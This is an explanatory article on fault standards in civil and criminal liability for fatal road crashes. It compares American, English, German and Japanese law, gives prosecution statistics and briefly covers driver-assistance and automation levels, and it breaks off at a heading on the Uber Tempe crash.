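# Criminal and civil liability for fatal accidents, and what the fault standards mean for automated vehicles and AI systems

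## Fault in civil and criminal law

When a person causes a fatal accident, the victim's family can sue for money and the state can prosecute for a crime. Both cases usually depend on fault, meaning how far the person's conduct or state of mind fell short of a legal standard, but criminal law generally requires a much greater degree of fault. Most drivers who kill someone by accident therefore face an insurance claim or a traffic ticket rather than a homicide charge. Legislators and judges wrote these rules with human drivers in mind. When software does some of the driving, flying or advising, the person closest to the death may have done very little, and hundreds of people may have built the software, each knowing only part of what went wrong.

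### Claims and prosecutions

In a civil claim, the dead person's relatives or estate sue the driver for ordinary negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. They must prove their case on the balance of probabilities (in American law, a preponderance of the evidence). They win if the court finds it even slightly more likely than not that the driver's negligence caused the death. The seriousness of the lapse makes little difference to the compensation, which is based on the family's loss. In practice the driver's insurer handles the claim and pays it, usually in a settlement before trial.

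The state decides whether to prosecute, whether or not the victim's family wants it to. The prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including the required mental state (*mens rea*). A conviction can bring prison, a criminal record and the loss of a licence, and insurance can't take on any of these for the driver. Because civil cases have a lower standard of proof, an acquitted driver can still lose a civil case over the same crash.

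Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. In England they apply the same two-stage test to road deaths as to every other offence, as the minister Alex Chalk told Parliament in a written answer (*Roads*, 2022). The evidence must offer a realistic prospect of conviction, and a prosecution must be in the public interest. The public interest stage can matter a good deal after a crash, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance deals separately with drivers who have killed a close friend or relative.

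### The Model Penal Code's four mental states

Most American discussion of criminal fault starts from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislation published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Code has no legal force of its own. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page from a free online casebook, describes it as an appeal to legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. Many states did so at least in part. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 302. General requirements of culpability* follows the Code almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely".

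Applied to a death, the four tests run as follows:

- A person kills *purposely* if causing the death is their "conscious object".
- A person kills *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause death, whether or not they want it to.
- A person kills *recklessly* if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of death. Given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation.
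- A person kills *negligently* if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Their failure to perceive it must be a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would have taken.

Recklessness and negligence concern the same kind of risk, but a reckless driver is aware of it and carries on, while a negligent driver fails to notice it. The risk must also be unjustifiable, because all driving carries some risk of killing someone. An ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient on board may be taking a substantial risk but have a good enough reason to take it.

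Negligence under the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, whereas a civil claim requires only a departure. Many lawyers call the higher standard "criminal negligence" to distinguish it from the civil one. Even so, the drafters treated it as an exceptional basis for punishment. Where a statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must by default prove at least recklessness.

The homicide provisions, reprinted in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, assign a crime to each mental state. Killing purposely or knowingly is murder, a first-degree felony. Killing recklessly is manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and killing negligently is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. A reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The drafters did not think they could define that line more precisely. They wrote in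 their commentary, quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, that the jury must decide when recklessness is bad enough to treat like purpose or knowledge. Regardless of how many people die, carelessness that falls short of a gross deviation is not homicide under the Code.

### California

California's Penal Code, which dates from 1872, still defines murder as a killing with "malice aforethought", and malice can be implied from circumstances that show "an abandoned and malignant heart". The legislature later added a separate offence for deaths on the road, vehicular manslaughter, and changed the required level of fault several times. The Supreme Court of California reviewed these changes in *People v. Watson* (1981). The first statute, in 1935, required only negligence. In 1941 legislators raised the standard to reckless disregard or wilful indifference, which meant proving that the driver was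 aware of the risk. According to the state's lawyers in *Watson*, few convictions followed because awareness was hard to prove. The legislature repealed that version in 1943 and adopted a gross negligence standard in 1945.

Under the current statute, section 192 of the California Penal Code as reproduced by FindLaw, a driver commits vehicular manslaughter by causing a death through an unlawful act short of a felony, or through a lawful act done in an unlawful manner, with or without gross negligence. An ordinary traffic infraction can be the unlawful act. For the offence without gross negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 593. Misdemeanor Vehicular Manslaughter* (2025), a standard instruction that judges read to juries, requires that the act was dangerous to human life in the circumstances and that the driver committed it with ordinary negligence. The instruction cites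 the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American civil law, as authority for its definition of ordinary negligence. California therefore has a homicide offence whose fault standard comes from civil law, although the prosecutor must still prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 592. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter* (2025) defines gross negligence as more than "ordinary carelessness, inattention, or mistake in judgment". The driver must have acted in a reckless way that created a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and a reasonable person would have known of that risk. Despite the word "reckless", this standard is closer to the Model Penal Code's negligence than to its recklessness, because the jury does not have to find that the driver noticed the risk. Section 192 of California's Penal Code lists street racing, taking part in a "sideshow"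 (a gathering that blocks a road for stunts) and driving over 100 miles per hour as conduct that may qualify.

Murder, unlike gross negligence, requires awareness of the danger, and *Watson* allowed drunk drivers to be charged with it. Robert Watson drank a lot of beer in a bar in Redding, ran a red light and skidded to a halt in the middle of the junction, narrowly missing another car. He then drove off at high speed. Experts estimated that he was driving at 84 miles per hour in a 35 mph zone before he braked and crashed, killing a woman and her six-year-old daughter. His blood alcohol half an hour later was 0.23 percent. Two lower courts refused to let the murder counts go ahead. The Supreme Court of California reinstated them because a jury could find that Watson knew he was endangering life and drove on regardless. He had driven to the bar knowing he would have to drive away, and the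 near miss and the skid marks suggested that he had recognized the danger.

The majority added that it did not encourage "the routine charging of second degree murder" in road deaths. Chief Justice Rose Bird, dissenting, thought the ruling would encourage such charges, and that anyone who drives to a party, has a few drinks and kills someone on the way home could be charged with murder. The legislature sided with the majority and wrote the *Watson* rule into section 192.

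Since then, California has found a way to create evidence of awareness before a fatal crash happens. When a court convicts someone of drunk driving, the judge must warn them that they could face a murder charge if they do it again and someone dies. Prosecutors can later use the warning to prove implied malice, as the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *Overview of Criminal Punishments for DUI and Related Offenses in California* (2026) explains. A law of September 2026 extends the warning to defendants who plead to a different or lesser offence, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 907* (2026). It was one of four drunk-driving measures Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month. Lewis and Hepler's *Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more* (2026) links the measures to a rise in deaths. Earlier in the year, a bill to make every intoxicated killing by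 a driver a felony failed in committee after labour and human rights groups argued that prosecutors already had enough discretion, as CalMatters' *Eight bills related to License to Kill advance in the Legislature* recounts.

### England

English law judges drivers mostly by how they drove rather than by their state of mind. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard, according to the law firm JMW's *What Is the Difference Between Death by Careless and Dangerous Driving?*. For driving to count as dangerous, the danger must also have been obvious to a competent and careful driver. Causing death by careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving are separate homicide offences.

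A driver can be convicted of causing death by dangerous or careless driving without having noticed any risk, and the dangerous driving offence has carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment since 2022. Under the Model Penal Code, a driver who never noticed the risk could be guilty of at most the lowest grade of homicide. English sentences are far below the maximum. In 2020, when the maximum was still 14 years, courts in England and Wales sentenced about 150 adults for causing death by dangerous driving, and 93 percent went straight to prison, for an average of four years and seven months. The courts sentenced about 120 adults for causing death by careless driving, of whom 31 percent went straight to prison, for an average of 12 months. The most common outcome for that offence was a suspended sentence. These figures come from the Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences*, which cautions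 that the pandemic may have affected them.

Gross negligence manslaughter is a more serious crime than the driving offences. It was created by judges and applies to doctors and builders as well as drivers. The prosecutor must show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death, caused the death, and was bad enough for a jury to call it criminal. Prosecutors rarely have much reason to charge manslaughter after a crash, because causing death by dangerous driving now carries the same maximum sentence and requires them to prove less.

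The table compares the two systems. The Californian penalties come from Public.Law's *Penal Code section 193* and *Penal Code section 191.5*, and from the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code.

| Offence | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | | |
| Vehicular manslaughter without gross negligence | Ordinary negligence | 1 year in jail |
| Vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence | Gross negligence | 6 years in prison |
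| Vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated | Ordinary negligence, plus intoxication | 4 years |
| Gross vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated | Gross negligence, plus intoxication | 10 years; 15 years to life with certain earlier convictions |
| Second-degree murder (*Watson*) | Conscious disregard for life | 15 years to life |
| **England** | | |
| Causing death by careless driving | Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver | 5 years |
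| Causing death by careless driving under the influence of drink or drugs | Careless driving, plus drink or drugs | Life |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | Driving far below that standard, with obvious danger | Life |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Gross breach of a duty of care, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Life |

### One death, five drivers

Suppose a driver travelling at 30 miles per hour hits and kills a cyclist. If the driver was watching the road and the cyclist swerved out too late for anyone to stop, there is normally no civil liability and no crime. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 510. Excusable Homicide*, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the killing was not an excusable accident.

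Suppose instead that the driver glanced at a map on the dashboard for two seconds, while the car traveled 88 feet. A civil court would probably find negligence, and the insurer would pay the family, perhaps with a deduction if the cyclist was careless too. Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would struggle to convict the driver of homicide. Nearly all drivers, including reasonable ones, glance away from the road at times, so it is hard to call the glance a gross deviation from reasonable conduct. California's misdemeanor could in principle apply, with up to a year in jail. In England, the glance fits the offense of causing death by careless driving, and JMW's *Death by Careless Driving Sentencing Guidelines* lists "a brief but avoidable distraction" under medium culpability. A driver could therefore be imprisoned in one jurisdiction for a glance that might not be homicide in another.

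If the driver was texting for ten seconds, the car travelled 440 feet while nobody watched the road. The family's loss is the same, so their civil claim barely changes, though they might now seek punitive damages. The texting matters much more in the criminal case. Under the Code, a driver who knew the danger and kept typing is reckless and guilty of manslaughter. A driver who never thought of the danger is guilty of negligent homicide if the jury thinks the lapse gross enough. Phone records can establish the ten seconds, but jurors have to infer whether the driver was aware of the danger. The Californian defence firm Shouse Law Group uses a similar case, in which a driver sends a text and kills a cyclist, as an example of vehicular manslaughter. Whether the offence is a misdemeanor or carries up to six years in prison depends on whether the negligence was gross. English prosecutors would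 probably charge causing death by dangerous driving.

Suppose next that the driver was drunk and racing another car. The insurer still owes the family compensation, and a court may well award punitive damages too. California does not let insurers cover those, so the driver would pay them personally. The prosecutor could charge gross vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated or, on *Watson*'s reasoning, second-degree murder. A jury convicted Vondetrick Carr of second-degree murder at a 2004 trial, according to an appeal opinion from the California Courts. He had driven drunk with four children in his car, run three red lights and hit a pickup truck at 70 miles per hour, killing one of the children. Under the Code, a jury would choose between manslaughter and murder by extreme indifference. In England, the charge would almost certainly be causing death by dangerous driving, with a possible life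 sentence.

Finally, suppose the driver aims at the cyclist and means to kill. This is murder everywhere, and in England a life sentence is mandatory. The family can still sue and could easily prove fault, but they may have more trouble collecting damages. California law bars insurers from paying for harm that a policyholder causes wilfully, so the family may be able to collect only from the driver's own assets. Insurance works best for families when the death was caused by mild carelessness, which is also when criminal law offers them the least.

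### Companies, punishment and liability without fault

Strict liability, which requires no fault, is common in civil law. In most American states, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took every reasonable precaution, though the injured person must still prove the defect. Criminal law restricts strict liability more. The *Model Penal Code* limits what it calls absolute liability to violations, which are minor offences below the level of crimes, and to offences under statutes outside the Code whose drafters plainly intended it. Many traffic offences are of this kind, so a driver who misread the speedometer can still be fined for speeding.

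A civil court can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the family's losses, to punish the defendant and deter others. Ordinary negligence is not enough. In California, the family must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, someone senior must have had that state of mind or approved the conduct. A large award can cost a manufacturer far more than a criminal fine would.

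A company can also commit a crime, although it has no mind in which to find intent or recklessness. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" includes a corporation where relevant, but legal systems differ over whose mind counts. American federal courts take the broadest view and hold a company responsible for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For most serious offences, the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the crime, carried it out or recklessly tolerated it. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor does not have to find one guilty manager, which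 is the usual obstacle in a large firm, where one engineer may know about a fault and another may know how often customers encounter it. The court can fine the company, but it can imprison individuals only if prosecutors charge them too.

American prosecutors often offer a large company a deferred prosecution agreement instead of seeking a conviction. They file a charge and suspend it while the company pays a penalty and keeps to set terms, such as reforming its safety procedures or accepting an outside monitor. If the company complies for the agreed period, usually a few years, they drop the charge. If it does not, they can resume the prosecution, normally using facts the company has already admitted. Defenders of these agreements say they spare workers and customers who did nothing wrong. Critics say they let rich defendants pay to avoid a conviction.

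### Driver assistance and automated driving

In a vehicle with automated driving features, the degrees of fault described above apply to the human only for the part of the driving that was still the human's job. The scale usually used to divide the driving between human and machine comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere a person could).

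At level 2, the software steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in at any moment. This is driver assistance, and Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. The human is still legally the driver, so a level 2 driver who texts for ten seconds is in much the same legal position as any other driver who does so.

Automated driving starts at level 3, where the software does the whole driving task, including watching for hazards, within set conditions such as slow motorway traffic. The human may look away but has to take over when the system alerts them. At level 4, no human has to take over. The car must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong or it reaches the limits of the area or weather it can handle, and nobody needs to be in it. Waymo's robotaxis work this way.

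The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. They also don't determine who is liable; legislatures and courts decide that. A company testing a level 4 car pays a safety driver to sit behind the wheel until the software is good enough. That person has the same duties as the driver of a level 2 car, even though the test car is designed to need no driver.

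## Why few drivers who kill are charged: the Twin Cities, 2010 to 2014

Prosecutors bring far fewer homicide charges after road deaths than the statutes seem to allow. One of the more thorough American counts is the Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016), which covers the 95 pedestrians killed by drivers in Minneapolis, St Paul and their suburbs between 2010 and 2014. Reporters used police and court files, death certificates and earlier press coverage to reconstruct every case, including what happened to the driver afterwards.

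Ninety-two drivers were involved in the 95 deaths, according to *Most Twin Cities Drivers Who Killed Pedestrians Not Charged*, a summary by the local radio station WJON. Five of them fled, and police had still not found them when the newspaper published. Courts convicted 28 drivers, about 30 percent, mostly of misdemeanours ranging from speeding to careless driving. Many of them got fines, probation or community service. The driver who killed Kaynard Gullekson as he crossed with the light in his wheelchair got probation and a $300 fine.

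Fourteen drivers went to prison, jail or a workhouse (a local jail for short sentences), but only nine served more than three months. All nine cases involved drunk driving, fleeing the scene or, in one case, a serious medical condition that made driving unsafe. Investigators can establish these facts from a blood test, the driver's absence from the scene or a medical file, without working out what the driver saw or thought just before the crash.

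### The deaths of Carol Wiggins and Charles Lord

Carol Wiggins walked home from work every day, using a crosswalk in Watertown, a small town west of Minneapolis. One evening in 2011 a driver hit her there, and she died of a brain injury weeks later. The driver said he hadn't seen her until it was too late. He didn't even get a traffic ticket. Mark Metz, the county attorney, told the Star Tribune that the driver wasn't drunk, speeding or on his phone, and that it was dark.

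Nobody disputed what happened to Wiggins, but the prosecutor had no explanation for why the driver failed to see her that a jury could call blameworthy. Missing a person in a crosswalk may well be careless, but darkness was a possible innocent explanation, and nothing the driver had done made it less believable.

Charles Roger Lord's death in 2014 looks much worse. Lord was checking out a hire bike on a Minneapolis sidewalk when a van, reportedly travelling fast, jumped the curb, hit him, dragged him across a vacant lot and crashed into a building. The driver ran away. After his arrest he blamed the steering and said he didn't know he had hit anyone. When the newspaper published two years later, prosecutors had not charged him with anything. Mike Freeman, the county attorney, said his office could not prove that the driver had been drinking or taking drugs, and could not rule out that a steering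 fault had caused the crash. If such a fault is a reasonable possibility, the prosecutor has to disprove it, and inspecting a wrecked van may not be enough to do that.

The driver may also have destroyed the best evidence against him by fleeing, because alcohol leaves the blood within hours. Minnesota has since made fleeing easier to punish. Drivers once had to stop only if they knew they had caused a major injury, but since 2014 they have had to stop and investigate after any collision.

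### Why prosecutors decline

One explanation is that ordinary negligence falls below the threshold for most felonies. A Californian prosecutor told CalMatters that, as a rule of thumb, a case is a felony if an average person hearing the facts would think the driving was really dangerous, and a misdemeanour if they would think "That's dumb but I've probably done it". New York's courts have set a more mechanical threshold, which lawyers there call the "rule of two". Prosecutors need at least two driving errors, such as speeding and failing to yield, to charge criminally negligent homicide, according to Streetsblog New York City's *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?* (2026). In 2006, Joseph Gentile entered a Brooklyn highway by an exit ramp, realised he was driving the wrong way, tried a U-turn across three lanes and collided with a motorcyclist, who died. New York's highest court overturned his homicide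 conviction, holding that the U-turn was unwise but not blameworthy enough.

South Dakota has no negligent homicide offence. When the state's attorney general, Jason Ravnsborg, hit and killed Joe Boever in 2020, prosecutors charged him with three misdemeanours, including using a mobile device while driving, which he had done about a minute before the impact. *Ravnsborg facing three misdemeanor charges for fatal crash* (2021), from the state's public broadcaster SDPB, reported that prosecutors could not charge vehicular homicide either, because he was sober. One of the prosecutors told AP that Ravnsborg's conduct was "at best" negligent. SDPB later looked for similar cases from 2016 to 2020 and found at least 31 sober drivers who had accidentally killed pedestrians. Twenty of them faced no charge for their driving, according to Dakota Free Press' *Ravnsborg's Court Punishment Typical of South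 Dakota's Lenience for Killer Drivers* (2022).

The difficulty of proof better explains the outcomes for those 20 drivers and the one who hit Wiggins. A high felony threshold cannot explain them, because traffic offences and careless driving require much less fault. With the victim dead, the driver is often the only witness, and has a right to stay silent. A lawyer told Lowrey (2020) that proving Ravnsborg was reckless would have taken a confession or clear evidence that he had ignored other people's safety. According to *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, about three-quarters of the pedestrians killed in the United States in 2024 died in the dark, and 24 percent were hit by drivers who fled. Prosecutors tend to bring charges where proof is easiest. Greater Greater Washington's *Drivers who kill people on bikes often don't get prosecuted* traced 32 cyclist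 deaths around Washington, DC, since 1971 in which the driver was at fault. Prosecutors charged 15 of the drivers, and nine of those cases involved drinking, fleeing the scene or both.

Prosecutors in Minnesota also want firm proof that the pedestrian was in the right place. Mark Lindgren hit Dorothy Hanson, aged 85, with his truck and sped off. The police concluded that he had room to stop, but that both had been inattentive and Hanson had misjudged his speed. A judge sentenced him to 90 days in a workhouse for leaving the scene and put part of the blame on Hanson. A victim's mistake does not excuse a driver who also made one, but it lets the defence argue that something else caused the death. Mistakes by pedestrians can explain only some of the decisions not to charge drivers. KALW's *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths* (2013) reports that investigators in the San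 Francisco Bay Area found 238 drivers at fault in a five-year period in which 434 pedestrians died, and that most of the 238 faced no charges.

Another theory is that prosecutors and jurors see themselves in the defendant because they drive too. The Californian rule of thumb suggests that something like this happens, but it is hard to separate from the law itself, which asks jurors to compare the driver with a reasonable person. English figures suggest that sympathetic juries are a small part of the problem. *Causing Death by Careless driving* (2018), a report by RoadPeace, a British charity for crash victims, cites research finding that 56 of the 57 drivers charged with that offence in one monitoring period pleaded guilty. Prosecutors may still drop weak cases because they expect an acquittal. One jury acquitted a lorry driver who hit Hilary Lee as she cycled ahead of him, even though the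 police estimated that she had been visible for 17 seconds.

Insurance is a weaker explanation for the lack of charges, because insurers also compensate the families of people killed by drunk drivers, and prosecutors readily charge drunk drivers. Insurance does make it practical to handle deaths through civil claims. Patrick Brown, an Ontario lawyer who has represented clients suing drivers for more than 25 years, told The Signal that there were no charges in the vast majority of the deaths he has handled. But civil claims don't always lead to compensation. In the one cyclist's case that Greater Greater Washington found had gone to a civil trial, a Maryland judge held the driver mainly responsible but awarded nothing, because the cyclist had also been negligent and Maryland bars recovery in that situation.

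In 2015 Minnesota's legislators raised the penalty for reckless driving that causes great bodily harm. The original proposal also covered careless driving, and it met resistance. Scott Newman, a state senator, said that most accidents are ordinary negligence and that if the law criminalised it, "all of us would be criminals". Careless driving was already a misdemeanour in Minnesota, so his argument is better understood as an objection to harsher penalties. On that reading, drivers should not face a serious conviction because a lapse that nearly everyone commits happened to hurt someone.

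### Other counts

Drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025, according to *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026) from GHSA, an association of state road safety offices. There seems to be no national count of the charges that followed. Journalists made most of the local counts, and these differ a good deal in which deaths they include.

*Getting away with vehicle murder*, an article in the Sacramento weekly SN&R, compared 148 road deaths in Sacramento County in the year to September 2019 with 17 felony manslaughter filings. The district attorney's office counted 19, plus 11 misdemeanour filings. Rod Norgaard, who ran the office's homicide bureau, objected that the 148 included drivers who had killed only themselves, head-on collisions that left nobody alive to charge, and crashes in which the police could not tell who was at fault. His office had declined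 only six of the cases referred to it. If these numbers are right, the police referred roughly 36 cases (30 filed and six declined), and most of the 148 deaths never reached a prosecutor. Susan Segal, the Minneapolis city attorney, likewise told the Star Tribune that only a small fraction of cases reached her office.

In 2025, CalMatters carried out a larger investigation, asking all 58 of California's district attorneys for their vehicular manslaughter cases since 2019. All but one supplied them. The reporters obtained driving records for more than 2,600 defendants, in a period when over 20,000 people died on the state's roads, or about one defendant for every eight deaths. The true ratio is somewhat higher because the reporters could not get every defendant's record. The 20,000 deaths again include those of drivers who caused their own deaths.

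| Place and period | Deaths or drivers counted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Twin Cities, 2010–14 (Star Tribune, WJON) | 92 drivers in 95 pedestrian deaths, whoever was at fault | 28 convicted, mostly of misdemeanours |
| Washington, DC, area, since 1971 (Greater Greater Washington) | 32 cyclist deaths with the driver at fault | 15 drivers charged |
| South Dakota, 2016–20 (Dakota Free Press) | At least 31 sober drivers who killed pedestrians | 11 cited or charged, all at a low level |
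| Sacramento County, 2018–19 (SN&R) | 148 road deaths of every kind | 17 to 19 felony and 11 misdemeanour filings |
| Los Angeles, 2010–19 (LAist) | 2,109 road deaths of every kind | 158 arrests for vehicular manslaughter |
| Halifax, Canada, 2018–25 (The Signal) | 20 pedestrian deaths | No criminal charge for 85 percent of drivers |
| New York City, January 2025 (Streetsblog New York City) | 10 pedestrian deaths in which police identified the driver | 7 charged with failing to yield, none with homicide |
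| England and Wales, 2017 (RoadPeace) | 1,444 fatal collisions of every kind | 462 prosecutions for causing death by careless or dangerous driving |

The Los Angeles figure is the lowest, partly because it counts arrests rather than charges, and prosecutors can charge a driver whom the police never arrested. The Washington figure is among the highest because it leaves out every crash in which nobody blamed the driver, but even there fewer than half of the drivers faced a charge.

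The New York count is the most recent American one, though it covers a single month. Three of the seven charged drivers had been sentenced when Streetsblog New York City published. They paid fines of $50, $200 and $250, and also had to do community service or take driving lessons. New York politicians have proposed a new misdemeanour, "death by vehicle", that would require only one traffic violation, but the bills have not reached a full vote in the state Senate. In September 2026 a Kansas prosecutor declined to charge involuntary manslaughter over a construction worker's death two months earlier, leaving the driver with a traffic citation (Weakley, 2026, *Driver in fatal July crash that killed construction worker in Prairie Village*).

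In California, even drivers charged with manslaughter may avoid a conviction. A law passed in 2020 lets judges divert almost any misdemeanour, even if the prosecutor objects. The judge pauses the case, sets conditions (sometimes hardly any) and dismisses it once the defendant has met them. CalMatters found about three dozen drivers who had avoided a vehicular manslaughter conviction this way, and suspects there are many more, because courts often seal the files. None of the cases appeared on the drivers' licence records, where a speeding conviction would have. Daniel Lowenthal, a Los Angeles judge who helped draft the law, defended diversion for some of these defendants, who might otherwise lose their jobs, but thought it fair to put the case on the driving record. According to GovBuddy's *SB 953* (2026), an Assembly committee held back a bill that would put such cases on the record in August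 2026, in the last weeks of the session.

### England's lower threshold

In August 2008, England made the change that Minnesota's legislators rejected. Until then, a driver who killed someone through carelessness faced only a charge of careless driving, which a driver might also get for backing into a tree. The court did not have to hear about the death. Brigitte Chaudhry founded RoadPeace after a van driver ran a red light and killed her son Mansoor in 1990. The driver got a small fine and three penalty points.

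The new offence of causing death by careless driving more than doubled the chance of a serious charge. In 2007, prosecutors in England and Wales brought 276 cases of causing death by dangerous driving, equal to 11 percent of that year's fatal collisions. In 2017, they brought 462 cases of causing death by dangerous or careless driving, equal to 32 percent. Convictions rose from 9 to 26 percent of fatal collisions. The percentages are approximate because a case can take more than a year to reach court.

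The new offence did not lead courts in England and Wales to jail large numbers of people for momentary lapses, which its opponents, including most of the legal profession and many members of the House of Lords, had predicted. Nor did prosecutors there use it on a large scale as an easy substitute for the dangerous driving charge, which campaigners had feared. Prosecutions for dangerous driving rose relative to fatal collisions, although 292 of these cases dropped out between the lower and higher courts over the decade while 309 careless driving cases were added, which suggests some bargaining down. In Scotland, dangerous driving prosecutions fell from 29 to seven in seven years, faster than fatal collisions did. The Scottish numbers are small, but they fit the campaigners' fear better than those from England and Wales.

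Sentences for the careless offence grew harsher. The share of convicted drivers in England and Wales who went straight to prison rose from 4 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2017. Suspended prison terms also became more common, while community sentences fell from 67 percent to 25 percent. RoadPeace concludes that courts have not imprisoned drivers for low-level carelessness. The court statistics can't establish that because they don't record how bad the driving was, and the charity concedes elsewhere in its report that only the case files could settle it. RoadPeace campaigns for stricter treatment of drivers, but its figures come from the Ministry of Justice.

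Nobody has shown that the offence saved lives. Fatal collisions fell by 42 percent between 2007 and 2017, but the drop began before the offence existed, and nearly all of it came before 2011. Only two cases had reached court by the end of 2008. Road deaths also fell in many other countries during the same recession. Yearly fatal collisions fell 7 percent between 2010, when prosecutions for the new offence peaked, and 2017, from 1,555 to 1,444.

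### Germany and Japan

In Germany and Japan, causing a death through ordinary negligence has long been a crime. Section 222 of the German Criminal Code sets the penalty at a fine or up to five years in prison, whether the death happens on the road or elsewhere. A sober driver with a clean record usually gets a fine scaled to income or a suspended sentence. Many cases end in a penal order, a written decision that a judge issues without a trial and that becomes final unless the driver objects. Prosecutors can drop a less serious case in return for a payment if the court consents. If the driver has already suffered enough from the crash, for instance by killing their own child, the court may convict without imposing a punishment.

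Japan moved its offence of negligent driving causing death or injury from the penal code to a special driving statute passed in 2013, according to *令和７年版 犯罪白書* (2025), the Ministry of Justice's annual white paper on crime. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Police refer drivers to prosecutors almost automatically. In 2025 prosecutors received 266,889 people suspected of this or closely related driving offences, 34 percent of all suspects in the country, according to the Ministry of Justice. Niigata Prefecture's *全国の交通事故*, a compilation of national crash statistics, records 287,023 injury crashes and 2,547 road deaths in Japan that year. That is nearly one suspect for every injury crash, and deaths can account for only about 1 percent of the cases.

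Senator Newman's prediction has more or less come true there, though the penalties are mild. Japanese prosecutors suspend prosecution in most of these cases, taking into account whether the driver has apologised and the insurer has paid. Most of the drivers they charge pay a fine without a full trial. Fatal cases go to trial more often, and the usual sentence is a suspended prison term. Far more drivers are criminals under German and Japanese law than under American law, and prosecutors and judges decide which of them deserve more than a fine. American legislators make much of that decision in advance by defining the crime more narrowly, so a family may never get an official finding that the driver did anything wrong.

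### Luck, recognition and deterrence

Many bereaved families object most to the lack of any such finding. Carol Wiggins's daughter asked why her mother's life did not merit even a traffic ticket. Allison Lyman's son, Connor Lopez, died near Sacramento in 2025 when a driver turned left across the path of his motorcycle. Lyman told CalMatters how much it hurt to hear a police officer keep calling the case "low-level". Jenny Jones, a member of the House of Lords, wrote in a foreword for RoadPeace that the old English law did not distinguish between "a death and a dent".

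The usual reply rests on what philosophers call moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in 1976. Two drivers look down to change the radio station. One looks up again and drives home, while the other kills a pedestrian. They behaved identically, and the outcomes differed only because of where the pedestrian happened to be walking. If punishment should follow blame, it is hard to see why one driver deserves prison and the other nothing. The Magistrates' Association made this argument against the English offence in 2005, warning that the consequences would come to outweigh culpability, which is likely to be at the lowest level for a careless driver.

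The Twin Cities data give the argument some support. Suburban drivers hit 969 pedestrians, while drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul hit about 2,100, but the suburban drivers killed nearly twice as many. A pedestrian hit in the suburbs was therefore about four times as likely to die. Chuck Marohn, who runs the planning group Strong Towns, blamed roads that combine fast traffic with shops and people on foot. Drivers choose their speed, within limits, but the road's design heavily affects whether a moment's inattention kills someone.

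Taken to its conclusion, though, the argument would remove distinctions that few people want to lose, such as the one between murder and attempted murder. It is also a weaker objection to naming the death in the charge than to imposing a long sentence. In 2001 RoadPeace asked for roughly that kind of charge, with offences centred on the death or injury and a range of sentences based on culpability. English law has since given more weight to results. In 2022 Parliament created an offence of causing serious injury by careless driving, with a maximum of two years in prison, according to the Sentencing Council.

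Lyman hopes that tougher consequences would make drivers think about their responsibility when they get behind the wheel, but the evidence for this is thin. Harsher punishment does not always go with fewer pedestrian deaths, according to SDPB's *fatal crash* coverage. South Dakota's neighbours all have tougher options for sober drivers who kill (SDPB, 2022). In Montana, for example, careless driving normally carries a fine of up to $100, but a driver who kills or seriously injures someone can face a $5,000 fine and six months in jail. Minnesota, where most of the Twin Cities drivers faced no charge, had the lowest rate of pedestrian deaths of any state in 2014. Comparisons between states prove little, since traffic and roads differ so much. But tougher penalties are also likely to have a weak effect because hardly anyone sets off expecting to kill, and a penalty cannot deter a lapse that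 the driver never notices. Penalties have a better chance of deterring decisions, such as drinking before driving or picking up a phone.

Taking away a licence can protect people even if it deters nobody, and the authorities often fail to do it. CalMatters obtained the records of Californian defendants and found that about 400 of them, or 15 percent, got a ticket or had another collision after the fatal crash. Joshua Daugherty killed a teenage passenger in 2009 and his girlfriend, Krystal Kazmark, in 2020. Both cases ended in misdemeanour convictions, and California gave him back his licence in July 2024. English courts are supposed to ban anyone convicted of causing death by careless driving for at least a year, with very limited exceptions. RoadPeace found that the courts exempted 21 percent in 2015.

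## Uber in Tempe: a safety driver pleads guilty, a company is cleared

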